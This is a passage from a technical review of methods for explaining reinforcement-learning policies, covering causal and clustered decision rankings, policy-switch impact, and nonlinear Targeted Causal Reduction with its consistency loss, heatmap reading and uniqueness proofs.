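McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the pass and fail counts with a direct estimate of an action's effect on the return. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, they define the effect as

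$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\left[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\right]$$

Here $V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0)$ is the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent takes $a_t$ at step $t$ and follows its policy at every other step. The second term averages the same quantity over random actions at step $t$. This measure is essentially the criticality of a single random action, with the return counted from the start. It does not use the pass mark, so a decision that raises an already good return still counts.

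They tested the ranking in twenty MiniGrid mazes with lava, using random actions as the default when pruning. Overall, it performed about as well as fault localisation, but they argue that the causal measure is more direct and easier to interpret.

Like criticality, however, this measure gives each of the two chances to pick up the key an effect of zero. McNamee and Chockler suggest that more elaborate causal methods could find combinations of actions that contribute jointly, but leave this to future work.

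Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, search for such groups directly. They collect two sets of episodes with opposite mutation rates. In the "+" set, the agent takes the default action in most states. Whenever it succeeds, they list the few states where it still followed the policy, since those decisions were enough for success. In the "−" set, the agent follows the policy in most states, and whenever it fails, they list the few states where it took the default action. Because luck also affects the reward, they can average it over several episodes for each division of states.

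They then give each state $s$ a weight in each list $D$ that contains it, and zero in the others:

$$w(D,s) = \frac{R(D)^2 - T}{\log_\delta\left(C(s)+\delta\right)}$$

$R(D)$ is the average reward for that list, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ is 0 for the "+" set and 1 for the "−" set. Before the division, a "+" list with a reward of 0.9 gives its states 0.81, while one with a reward of 0.3 gives them 0.09. A "−" list with a reward of 0.2 gives its states −0.96. The denominator reduces the weight of states that appear in many lists, where $C(s)$ is the number of lists that contain $s$. If $\delta$ is 10, the denominator is 2 for a state that appears in 90 lists, which halves its weight.

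Finally, they apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of states whose weights vary most from list to list. The states with the largest coefficients in each combination form a cluster. They rank the clusters by letting the policy choose actions in only one cluster at a time and comparing the average rewards.

Levin and Chockler single out Bowling and Krull as the Atari games where their clustering method seemed to work best. In both, all three versions of the clustering (from "+" lists, "−" lists or both) recovered most of the reward with fewer restored states than fault localisation. When measured by steps taken under the original policy, the "+" clusters beat every other method in Krull. In Bowling, the "−" clusters roughly matched a ranking by visit frequency, reaching 80% of the reward sooner and 95% later. In many other games, clustering beat either fault localisation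 or the frequency ranking, but not both, and they recommend trying several methods.

They infer that Krull contains states that have little effect individually but a large effect together. The pruning results are consistent with this but do not test it. A direct test would use the default action in each state of one cluster separately, then in all of them at once, and check whether the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

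Clusters can also form when decisions do not interact, because a list contains only states that the agent visited, and neighbouring positions on the same route tend to appear together. The method also ignores the sign of the coefficients, so one cluster may contain both states that usually occur together and states that usually replace each other.

### Switching to a baseline policy for good

A default action usually replaces only scattered decisions, and the policy makes the rest. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, a doctoral thesis at Brown University, instead considers a permanent switch to a baseline policy. The agent follows its own policy $\pi_0$ until it first reaches a state $s^*$, then follows the baseline policy $\pi_1$ to the end of the episode. The impact of the switch is the expected return from the start without it, minus the expected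 return with it. Lee looks for the state where switching has the largest impact.

The calculation uses *occupancy frequencies*, the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Both versions of the episode are identical until the agent reaches $s^*$, so the rewards before that point cancel and only the visits afterwards matter:

$$I(s^*) = \sum_s R(s)\left[M_{\pi_0}(s) - M_{\pi_1}(s)\right]$$

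$R(s)$ is the reward for entering state $s$, and $M_{\pi_0}(s)$ and $M_{\pi_1}(s)$ are the occupancy frequencies after $s^*$ if the agent keeps its policy or switches, respectively. The algorithm computes the frequencies by repeated updates, much as standard methods compute the value of a state.

Lee demonstrates the method on a 4 × 3 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 in the lava and −0.04 for each step. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. The optimal policy avoids the lava, while the baseline takes the shortest path to the goal. If the agent takes the baseline's action once and then returns to the optimal policy, the loss is largest on the square beside the lava, at 0.066. But the optimal agent rarely reaches that square, so permanently switching to the baseline's action there lowers the expected return from the start by only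 0.008. A permanent switch lowers that return most, by 0.029, on the square to the right of the start. The agent lands there by slipping, and the baseline then heads towards the lava side while the optimal policy turns back.

Lee's measure therefore accounts for how often the agent reaches a state, unlike a comparison of action values in that state. In blackjack, with the dealer's fixed rules as the baseline, the switch mattered most when the player held 16.

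The method requires the environment's transition probabilities and a finite number of states, so it does not apply directly to a black-box simulator or to a system with continuous states, such as a pendulum. If the simulator can save its state, an experimenter could estimate the impact by running both continuations from each first visit to $s^*$.

A baseline policy is often a fairer comparison than a random action, particularly if it is a controller that someone might use instead. But because the baseline stays in control after it takes over, a large impact may come from any of its later decisions. To find the decision responsible, one would have to return control to the original policy after one step, after two, and so on, and see when the loss appears.

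## Learning one summary cause from many perturbed episodes

A ranking scores each state or step separately, so the analyst still has to work out what the important ones have in common. Targeted Causal Reduction (TCR) condenses each episode into a single number, the *high-level cause* $Z$, and aims for perturbations to affect the return only through $Z$. Kekić and colleagues developed a nonlinear version, nTCR, to explain reinforcement-learning policies.

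The reduction is "targeted" because the analyst chooses the outcome to explain, here the return, and keeps only what affects it. TCR began as a method for scientific simulations, and *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) motivates it with an example from physics. Several masses connected by springs move while outside forces push them. Predicting the path of each mass takes a set of linked equations. But the sum of the sideways forces over time is enough to predict how fast the group's centre of mass is moving sideways at the end, because the springs cannot move the centre of mass. If friction slows the masses, earlier forces count for less in the sum. No law of physics gives such a summary for a trained policy, so it has to be learned from perturbed episodes.

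### A model with two variables

The full system consists of every state, action and reward in an episode. For the pendulum, this includes the angle, the speed of rotation and the torque at each of the 75 perturbed steps, and the 125 rewards that follow. The summary model has only two variables, $Z$ and the return $Y$:

$$Z := \mu_Z + \omega(\delta) + W_1, \qquad Y := \alpha Z + \beta + W_0$$

Here $\delta$ is the whole sequence of shifts in an episode, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are independent, normally distributed noise terms with variances $\sigma_Z^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$. Without shifts, $Z$ averages $\mu_Z$. The return rises by $\alpha$ points when $Z$ rises by 1.

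Two learned functions connect this model to the full system. The *tau map* calculates $Z = \tau(X)$, where $X$ is all the states and actions in an episode. The *omega map* calculates how far a sequence of shifts moves $Z$. The shifts do not appear in the equation for $Y$, so in this model they can affect the return only by changing $Z$.

An experimenter can find out what a sequence of shifts does either by running the policy with the shifts and summarising the resulting episodes with the tau map, or by converting the shifts with the omega map and applying the result to the summary model. *Interventional consistency* is the requirement that both methods give the same distribution of $Z$ and $Y$.

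### One round of learning

Training brings the two results closer together in five steps:

1. Draw a sequence of shifts.
2. Run many episodes with those same shifts, each with new randomness, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Calculate $Y$ for each episode, and $Z$ with the current tau map.
4. Calculate the joint distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ that the summary model predicts after the omega map has shifted $Z$.
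5. Measure the difference between the two distributions, average it over many sequences, and adjust both maps and the summary model's parameters to reduce it.

Kekić and colleagues ran all the episodes in advance, so only the last three steps had to be repeated. They trained on 80% of the data and set aside the rest for validation and testing. Running the episodes took most of the computation. For each pendulum policy, it took about 150 CPU core-hours, while learning the maps took about two hours on a single GPU. For the table-tennis robot, the figures were about 3,400 core-hours and five hours.

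The training never needs the policy's weights or the simulator's equations. It does need the states, which the simplest black-box methods can do without.

### The consistency loss

The difference in step 5 is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions and equals zero only when they are identical. The *consistency loss* is its average over sequences of shifts:

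$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat P^{(\delta)}(Y,Z)\;\big\|\;P^{(\omega(\delta))}(Y,Z)\right)\right]$$

$\hat P^{(\delta)}$ is the distribution in the episodes run with shifts $\delta$, and $P^{(\omega(\delta))}$ is the summary model's prediction.

The KL between arbitrary distributions is hard to estimate from samples. Kekić and colleagues therefore replace the measured distribution with the normal distribution that has the same averages, variances and covariance, which gives an exact formula. The loss for one sequence then has two parts, and the consistency loss is the average of their sum:

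$$\text{cause} = \frac12\left[\frac{(\hat\mu_Z - \mu_Z - \omega(\delta))^2 + \hat\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_Z^2} - \ln\frac{\hat\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_Z^2} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{mechanism} = \frac12\left[\frac{(\hat\mu_Y - \alpha\hat\mu_Z - \beta)^2 + (\hat b - \alpha)^2\hat\sigma_Z^2 + \hat v}{\sigma_W^2} - \ln\frac{\hat v}{\sigma_W^2} - 1\right]$$

A hat marks a value measured in the episodes with shifts $\delta$. In those episodes, $\hat b$ is the slope of the line that best predicts $Y$ from $Z$, and $\hat v$ is the variance of the returns around that line. The cause part is zero when the shifts move $Z$ as far as the omega map predicts and leave its spread unchanged. The mechanism part is zero when the return depends on $Z$ in the same way whatever the shifts are.

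In an invented example, a summary model has $\mu_Z = 0$, $\sigma_Z = 1$, $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = -30$ and $\sigma_W = 5$. The omega map predicts that one sequence of shifts will raise $Z$ by 0.5. In 100 episodes with those shifts, $Z$ averages 0.8 and the return averages −28, while the spread and the slope match the model. The cause part of the loss is $\frac12 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$. When $Z$ averages 0.8, the model predicts an average return of −22, so the mechanism part is $\frac12 \times 6^2/25 = 0.72$, which is most of the loss. The shifts raised $Z$ by 0.8 but the return by only 2 points instead of 8, so the tau map must be counting something that correlates with high returns but doesn't cause them.

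Training on perturbed episodes guards against the confounding in ordinary records. In the invented records from step 150 of a pendulum episode, full torque coincided with low returns only because the pendulum was already tipping. If $Z$ were 1 for full torque and 0 otherwise, the summary model could fit those records perfectly, but it would predict returns far too low for episodes in which perturbations imposed full torque on an upright pendulum. Reducing the loss requires a different $Z$, such as one that also depends on how far the pendulum has tipped.

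A summary can have a low loss and still explain little. In the earlier hypothetical pendulum experiment, returns varied by 300 points among episodes with the same shifts, and the true average returns of different sequences varied by 50. A summary model that ignored the shifts, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\omega = 0$, would have a loss of only $\frac12\ln(1 + 50^2/300^2)$, or about 0.014. An analyst should compare the learned model's loss with this baseline.

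The loss also averages over sequences, whereas some other methods minimise the worst case. A rare combination of shifts that makes a policy fail badly barely affects the average, so the summary may miss it.

### Straight-line maps

The original version of TCR, which appeared at the UAI conference in 2024, uses a weighted sum for each map:

$$\tau(X) = \sum_{j}\sum_{t} w_{j,t}\,X_t^j, \qquad \omega(\delta) = \sum_t v_t\,\delta_t$$

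$X_t^j$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$, so each variable has one weight at each step.

The two maps can look quite different, as Kekić and colleagues show with a chain of four variables, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each variable passes its full value to the next. The tau weights are (0, 0, 1), because $X_3$ contains everything that reaches $Y$. The omega weights are (1, 1, 1), because a shift to any of the three changes $Y$ equally. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ passed on only half of their value, as when a policy corrects half of each error, the tau weights would stay the same but the omega weights would become (0.25, 0.5, 1). The tau map therefore shows where the influence on the return can be measured, and the omega map shows where a shift would change the return.

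In another of their experiments, a ball rolls in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hump. It starts on the left and loses speed to friction, so it ends up in one of the valleys. The researchers added small random changes to its speed throughout the run and learned what determined the final valley. The learned weights emphasised the ball's speed and position just before it reached the hump, even though its position shortly before the end would be the best predictor. By contrast, methods that learn to predict the return from ordinary episodes can mark a moment as important because it reveals the outcome.

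The cause part of the loss may explain this. An early push changes the ball's speed at the hump by a fairly steady amount, which fits the idea of shifting $Z$. The same push affects the final position mainly by changing the chance of ending in each valley, which a shifted normal distribution describes poorly.

A linear tau map cannot show that a middle value is best. Suppose an agent finishes at position −1, 0 or 1 equally often, with returns of −1, 0 and −1. The best straight line through these points is flat, so the map would give the position a weight of zero, even though the position determines the return. The same happens with a pendulum that should be upright, since tipping to either side is bad. A linear map also treats every increase in a variable alike, so it cannot separate two groups of episodes that succeed in different ways.

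### Maps made of bumps

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, the slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, keep the summary model linear and normal so that it stays easy to interpret, and make the two maps nonlinear. They build each map from Gaussian bumps, functions with the shape of a normal curve:

$$\tau(X) = \sum_{j}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(X_t^j - \mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

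Each bump responds to values near its centre $\mu_{j,k}$ and hardly to values far away. The centres and widths are fixed in advance, and training sets only the weights. The omega map has the same form, with shifts in place of states and actions. The formula in the slides and the preprint has a single bump for each variable and step, which could mark only one range of values as good or bad. In the experiments, each variable had 128 bumps at each step for the pendulum and 32 for the table-tennis robot.

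In the example with three positions, one bump centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 is enough. It gives $Z = 1$ at position 0 and $Z = 0.135$ at positions −1 and 1. The line $Y = 1.16Z - 1.16$ then gives the required returns of 0 and −1. The return is still a linear function of $Z$ because the bump accounts for the nonlinear relationship between position and return.

This flexibility takes many more parameters. Over 75 steps, a linear tau map for the pendulum has 225 weights, and one made of 128 bumps has 28,800. The bumps overlap heavily to keep the map smooth. Their centres are evenly spaced between the lowest and highest values in the data, and each has a standard deviation of one sixteenth of that range. For the pendulum's angle this is about 22 degrees, so the map will tend to blur any finer pattern. For the table-tennis robot, Kekić and colleagues used fewer, narrower bumps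 because graphics-card memory was limited.

The contributions of different variables and steps add up, which makes the maps easy to read but means they can't represent some patterns. Suppose that turning clockwise is good when the pendulum is on the left and bad when it is on the right, and the reverse is true of turning anticlockwise. A sum of one number for the side and one for the direction cannot express this. The two good combinations together include each side and each direction once, and so do the two bad ones, so both pairs have the same total. The angle at later steps can partly make up for this, because it shows where the pendulum went.

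### Keeping the cause close to normal

With flexible maps, the Gaussian approximation creates a loophole because the consistency loss contains only one of the two terms in the full KL. It includes the difference between the measured distribution's normal approximation and the summary model, but omits how far the measured distribution is from normal. For example, if half the episodes have $Z = -1$ and half have $Z = 1$, their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so the cause part of the loss is the same as for a standard normal distribution.

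A flexible tau map can exploit this and match the averages and variances by bending $Z$ into odd shapes. In tests on artificial causal models, Kekić and colleagues found that $Z$ could develop several peaks when the perturbations were weak compared with the system's own noise. They therefore add a *normality penalty*. For each sequence of shifts, they rescale the values of $Z$ to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then measure how far their distribution is from the standard normal one:

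$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\int \left|F_{\delta}(x) - \Phi(x)\right|dx\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$$

$F_\delta(x)$ is the share of rescaled values below $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the same share for the standard normal distribution. The integral is the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a $Z$ that is always −1 or 1, the distance is 0.54.

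In practice, Kekić and colleagues average the gap between the two curves over evenly spaced points from −4 to 4, which gives about an eighth of the integral. They also replace the sudden jumps in $F_\delta$ with smooth steps, because training depends on how a small change in each value of $Z$ would alter the penalty. For the pendulum they set the weight $\eta$ to 10. The two-valued $Z$ would then add about 0.67 to the total, nearly as much as the mechanism error in the invented example.

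The penalty makes $Z$ easier to interpret, since an episode has either more or less of it. But some outcomes fall into groups. In the table-tennis task, a hit earns a reward of up to 1, depending on where the ball lands, while a miss earns a negative reward equal in size to the smallest distance between ball and racket. If hits and misses have different causes, a $Z$ whose distribution has two peaks might describe them more accurately, but the penalty discourages this. Kekić and colleagues accept that some applications may need a summary model that is neither linear nor normal, which would be harder to interpret.

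They also use only one cause. The linear version can learn several, with extra penalties that make each cause draw on different variables and keep any one cause from accounting for the whole effect. For the spring-connected masses, it separated sideways from vertical motion. The nonlinear version could probably be extended in the same way, but if a policy has two unrelated faults, the current version has to fit both into a single $Z$.

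### Reading the tau map

The tau map becomes a set of heatmaps, one for each variable. Time runs left to right and the variable's value runs bottom to top. The colour at each point shows how much that value at that step adds to $Z$. In the pendulum heatmaps, red marks values that raise $Z$ and blue marks values that lower it. Each episode traces one line across each heatmap, and adding up the amounts along all its lines gives $Z$.

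For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 5 and, at step 30, an angle of −1 radian adds 0.3 to $Z$ while an angle of 1 radian subtracts 0.4. If two episodes differ only in this angle, the model predicts that the one with −1 radian will have a return 3.5 points higher.

The colours have no fixed unit. Doubling $Z$ and halving $\alpha$ gives an equivalent model, and so does reversing the sign of both, in which case red would mean a low return. In fits of the linear version to two pendulum policies, $\alpha$ was 5.68 for one and 94.04 for the other. Each fit sets its own scale, so the larger $\alpha$ does not mean that $Z$ matters more for the second policy. Readers need to multiply the colours by $\alpha$ before comparing policies.

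Comparisons also work better within a column than between columns, because adding a constant to every value at one step and subtracting it at another leaves $Z$ unchanged. A uniformly red column therefore carries no information. Broad bands are more trustworthy than single points, because training can put the same information at either of two neighboring steps. For example, the pendulum's angle at step 31 follows almost entirely from its angle and speed at step 30. The angle is measured from −π to π, so a pendulum hanging straight down appears at both the top and bottom edges of the heatmap.

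The tau map shows which values at which times go with a high or low return, but the policy can't control some of those values. An unlucky starting angle can colour the early steps blue, although no action could have changed that angle. The torque heatmap needs particular care because the torque includes the policy's reactions to problems that have already begun.

### Reading the omega map

The omega map shows which pushes would help. It needs a heatmap only for the actions, because the experimenter shifts nothing else. The vertical axis is the size of the shift, and the colour is the amount it adds to $Z$. According to the summary model, the average return for a given sequence of shifts is

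$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \delta] = \alpha\,(\mu_Z + \omega(\delta)) + \beta$$

so each column, multiplied by $\alpha$, shows how the average return responds to a shift at that step. Near a shift of zero, the steepness of the column times $\alpha$ corresponds to the slope $g_t$ of the return. The rest of the column shows how the response bends. If $\alpha$ is positive, the common patterns have these meanings:

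| Colours in one column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red for negative shifts, blue for positive ones | A lower action at this step would raise the average return |
| Red near zero, blue at both ends | On average, a push in either direction does harm |
| The same colour throughout | Shifts at this step have no visible effect |

The colours at the ends of a column are not very reliable. The pendulum heatmaps of Kekić and colleagues show shifts from about −7.65 to 7.51, but the environment clips the torque, so any shift above 4 has the same effect as a shift of 4, as long as the policy's own torque is within the limits. Large shifts are also rare, so the colours there are based on few episodes.

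The omega map takes only the shifts as input, not the state, so opposite effects can cancel in it as they do in an average slope. For the agent that always moves halfway to 0 and starts equally often at 1 and −1, the first column would be red in the middle and blue at the ends, as if the policy were acting well. The tau map would show that positions near 0 are best at every step, and the agent's paths would show that it gets there too slowly. Finding this fault requires checking both the tau map and the episodes.

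The analyst also cannot combine the best shift from every column, because the omega map adds up the effects of separate shifts and leaves out their interactions. In the three-step example, where the agent starts at 1 and has an offset of 0.1, the best shifts are −0.67, −0.44 and −0.3, with predicted gains of 0.58, 0.24 and 0.09. Their predicted total gain is 0.92, which is impossible because the return is −0.61 without shifts and can't exceed 0. Applying all three raises the return by only 0.32, because the first shift already brings the agent close to 0 and the others push it past 0.

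## When the learned cause is unique

Both heatmaps describe one fitted summary. If training could have produced a very different tau map that fits the same episodes equally well, the colours are partly an accident of training and do not explain the policy.

Flexible maps make this a real risk. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies a related method, which tries to find a simple algorithm inside a neural network by learning a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. If the map can be any function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under mild conditions. In the paper's experiments, the maps reached near-perfect accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights. They also worked on new test data, so testing on held-out episodes does not reliably expose the problem.

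Kekić and colleagues allow less freedom because the analyst chooses the return $Y$ in advance and the summary model has a fixed form. They prove that under certain conditions at most one high-level cause fits exactly.

### The conditions

The result covers systems of the form

$$X := f(X) + U + i, \qquad R := f_0(R, X) + U_0$$

$X$ contains all the states and actions that the tau map uses, and $R$ contains the rewards. For each state or action, $f(X)$ is the contribution of its causes, $U$ is its noise and $i$ is its shift. The conditions are:

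- The noise and the shift simply add to each state and action, as in the formula, and the noise in $X$ is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in $X$ has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency when one breaks a function down into waves.
- $Z$ has an effect on the return, so $\alpha \neq 0$.
- The summary model matches the full system exactly for every possible shift to every state and action.

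If such a summary exists, it is unique, except that one can multiply $Z$ by a constant or add a constant to it.

### The proof

Suppose that two tau maps, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, both fit exactly, and rescale them so that they share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both must predict the correct average return for every shift $i$:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_i[\tau(X)] + \beta = \mathbb{E}_i[Y] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_i[\tau'(X)] + \beta$$

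Since $\alpha$ is not zero, the difference $d = \tau' - \tau$ must average to zero under every shift. If $\alpha$ were zero, the average return would not constrain $Z$.

The next step uses the additive noise. Rearranging the equation for $X$ gives $X - f(X) = U + i$. Causes come before their effects, so one can work out the whole episode from $v = U + i$, one variable at a time. Any function of the episode is therefore a function of $v$. Writing $h(v)$ for the difference $d$ in the episode that $v$ produces, and $p$ for the density of the noise, we get

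$$\int p(v - i)\,h(v)\,dv = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

This integral is a *convolution*, which slides the noise density along $h$ and takes a weighted average at each position. The Fourier transform turns a convolution into a product:

$$\hat p(\xi)\,\hat h(\xi) = 0 \quad \text{for every frequency } \xi$$

(Strictly, the first factor is the transform of the density's mirror image, which has the same zeros.) Since $\hat p$ is never zero, $\hat h$ must be zero everywhere, so $h$ is zero and the two tau maps are the same. The omega map is also unique, because $\omega(i)$ is how much the shift changes the average of $Z$.

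Taking the Fourier transform of $h$ requires some limit on how fast $h$ grows. *The Convolution Theorem of Hajek and Le Cam* (2013) uses a theorem by Norbert Wiener for the case where $h$ is bounded. This case covers maps made of finitely many Gaussian bumps, since they are bounded.

Uniform noise shows why the transform must not vanish. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, then $v$ is spread evenly over an interval of length 2, whatever the shift. The wave $\cos(\pi v)$ repeats every 2 units, so it averages to zero over any such interval. Adding this wave to $Z$ therefore never changes an average, and the proof cannot rule it out.

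Many common kinds of noise meet the condition. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) lists normal, Laplace and logistic noise as having a transform that is non-zero almost everywhere, and for these three it is never zero. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) gives sufficient conditions based on infinite divisibility, meaning the noise can be written as a sum of any number of independent, identically distributed parts.

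### Which systems have an exact summary

The uniqueness result does not show that an exact summary exists. Kekić and colleagues prove existence for a narrower family, in which all the noise is normal and the return depends on the states and actions only through $X - f(X)$, the part of each variable that its causes do not explain. With one weight for each variable in $b$, the return and the exact summary are

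$$Y = b^\top\big(X - f(X)\big) + \text{noise}, \qquad Z = b^\top\big(X - f(X)\big), \qquad \omega(i) = b^\top i$$

The proof uses $X - f(X) = U + i$, which gives the cause as $Z = b^\top U + b^\top i$. The noise $U$ is jointly normal, so $b^\top U$ is normal, and the shifts $i$ change the mean of $Z$ by $b^\top i$ but not its variance.

The earlier chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ belongs to this family, as do other linear systems with normal noise. With weights of 1, the cause in the chain is $X_1 + (X_2 - X_1) + (X_3 - X_2) = X_3$, which matches the linear method's result.

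Nonlinear systems have to meet a much odder requirement. In a pendulum, the return would have to depend on the unexplained part of the angle, which is the gap between the actual angle and the one that physics predicts from the previous step. The pendulum's reward depends on the angle itself, so a pendulum policy is unlikely to have an exact summary of this kind. Kekić and colleagues do not expect the family to cover every nonlinear system that has an exact summary, and they use it mainly to test their algorithm.

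### Where the robot experiments depart from the conditions

Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for these model classes. The comparison below with the pendulum and table-tennis tasks is an inference from their stated conditions, not a result they report.

The experiments in both tasks shift only the actions. The pendulum's tau map covers the angle, speed and torque at 75 steps. The theorem needs shifts to all 225 of these variables, but the experiment shifts only the 75 torques. In their work on the linear method, Kekić and colleagues prove that the learned cause may not be unique when only some of the variables are shifted. If the experimenter shifts only $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the chain, then $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ both fit exactly, because every shift reaches $Y$ through both variables. $X_3$ predicts the return better, but Kekić and colleagues consider $X_2$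 the better causal explanation because the experimenter intervened on it.

The same ambiguity affects conditions that the policy cannot control. Suppose the return is the sum of a randomly varying torque, an advantage from the starting position and noise, all independent and normal. The experimenter can shift the torque but not the starting position. $Z$ could be the torque alone, with the starting advantage counted as noise in the return, or the torque plus the starting advantage. Both fit exactly, but only the second would colour the starting position on the map.

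The theorem also requires noise in every state and action. The pendulum simulator is deterministic apart from its random start, so the angle at one step exactly equals the previous angle plus the speed times the step length. Taking any amount of weight off one angle and putting the matching weights on the previous angle and the speed therefore leaves $Z$ unchanged in every episode. The only exceptions are steps where the angle jumps from π to −π. Infinitely many linear tau maps thus give the same $Z$, and no number of episodes can separate them. Adding noise to the simulator would remove this exact redundancy. Kekić and colleagues did so in the earlier experiment with a ball and two valleys, where they varied the ball's speed at random at every step, separately from the recorded shifts. A policy that draws its actions at random adds noise to the torque, but not to the physics.

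The shifts are also limited in size and number. Near the torque limits, the torque is clipped, so a shift no longer simply adds to it. The 75 shifts have about $4 \times 10^{22}$ possible sign combinations, and the experiment tried 100,000 sequences. For the linear method, a finite number of sequences is enough. If the system is linear with normal noise and the experimenter shifts every variable in the tau map, uniqueness requires undisturbed episodes and as many linearly independent shift sequences as there are variables. Kekić and colleagues could not derive an equivalent result for nonlinear maps.

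Restricting the maps to a fixed set of bumps helps somewhat, because the tau map is then a weighted sum and each training sequence gives one equation relating the weights to an average return. The pendulum data provide 80,000 equations for 28,800 weights. For the table-tennis robot, a map that covers all 30 state and action variables over 150 steps has 144,000 weights, more than the number of equations. Even the pendulum's equations don't determine all the weights. The bumps for the starting angle have the same average whatever the shifts, and neighbouring bumps overlap so much that the data barely distinguish them. Training also uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours some maps over others that fit equally well, for reasons unrelated to the policy.

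Finally, the theorem assumes an exact fit, and it does not guarantee that two nearly exact maps are similar. The requirement that $\alpha$ be nonzero is easier to meet. In the table-tennis fit $\alpha$ was only 0.0013, but its size depends on the arbitrary scale of $Z$.

The guarantee therefore lapses for the tau map in both tasks. The omega map is on firmer ground, because an exact summary has to satisfy

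$$\alpha\,\omega(\delta) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \delta] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{no shifts}]$$

The right-hand side contains only measurable average returns, so any two exact summaries have the same omega map, up to scale, over the shifts the experimenter tried. In the shortened chain, the omega weights for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal for both versions of $Z$.

### The conjecture about limited shifts

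Kekić and colleagues suspect that even shifting every variable would not guarantee a unique solution if some region of possible shifts never occurred. They conjecture that, in that case, if one tau map reduces the consistency loss to zero, infinitely many others do too.

The argument reverses the proof. It starts with any function $k(i)$ that is zero for all the shifts in the experiment but not for some others. Dividing the Fourier transform of $k$ by that of the noise density gives the Fourier transform of a function $h$ whose convolution with the noise density is $k$. Adding $h$ to $Z$ does not change the average of $Z$ for any shift in the experiment.

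Laplace noise gives a case that one can work out by hand. Its transform is $1/(1+t^2)$, as *Adaptive minimax multivariate \(L^1\)-deconvolution* (2026) notes, and dividing by this gives $h = k - k''$, where $k''$ is the second derivative. Suppose there is one variable and the shifts lie between −1 and 1. Let $k$ be zero in that range and $(|i|-1)^3$ outside it. Then

$$h(v) = (|v|-1)^3 - 6(|v|-1) \quad \text{for } |v| > 1$$

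and $h(v) = 0$ otherwise. The altered cause is 5 lower when $v = 2$ and 9 higher when $v = 4$. Without any shift, the two causes differ in 37% of episodes, but the differences cancel exactly on average, and they do so for every shift between −1 and 1. A shift of 3 would expose them, because the averages would then differ by 8. Any multiple of $h$ works equally well, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

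This example matches only the averages, but the consistency loss also depends on the spread of $Z$ and its relationship with the return. Kekić and colleagues expect that some of the infinitely many choices of $k$ would match these too, but they have not proved it.

As stated, the conjecture appears to fail for normal noise. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (2020) quotes a standard theorem by Lehmann and Romano on exponential families, which include normal distributions with a known variance and an unknown mean. The theorem says that if a function averages to zero for every mean in some box, however small, the function is zero. With normal noise, shifts that fill any such box would therefore determine the tau map. Dividing the transforms does not produce a usable function in this case because the transform of normal noise shrinks too quickly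 at high frequencies.

In practice, this uniqueness is fragile. Suppose the noise is standard normal and we add a wave of height 1 to $Z$. The table shows the most this wave can change the average of $Z$ under any shift.

| Length of one wave, in standard deviations of the noise | Largest change in the average of $Z$ |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 |

No practical number of episodes would reveal the shortest wave from averages alone, but the loss could still penalize it. If $Z$ is otherwise equal to $v$, the wave raises the variance of $Z$ from 1 to 1.5, so the slope that relates the return to $Z$ within each sequence falls by a third. The danger is an altered map that keeps the averages, the variance and the slope all almost right. Kekić and colleagues suspect that highly flexible maps can learn such alterations.

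### Recovering a known answer

To test whether training can find the unique solution, Kekić and colleagues generated 10 random models from the family with a known exact summary. Each had nine causes and one target. Small random neural networks determined how the causes influenced one another, and the weights $b$, the noise and the shifts came from a standard normal distribution. For each model they drew 10 million sets of shifts and 1,024 samples per set. They used large neural networks, with about 12 million parameters, for the two maps because they were testing recovery, not trying to produce readable heatmaps. Each run took about 48 hours on a GPU.

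The consistency loss fell to nearly zero, and both maps converged to the known solution. The researchers measured the distance between the learned and true $Z$ after rescaling. According to their printed formula, this distance equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - r^2}{n}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two and $n$ the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, even a completely unrelated $Z$ would score only 0.01. The fall in the score during training is therefore better evidence than its final size.

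The test shows that the training procedure can succeed when all the conditions hold. It shifted every cause, and it used 100 times as many sets of shifts as the pendulum experiment for about an eighth as many shifted variables. It did not use the bump maps from the robot experiments.

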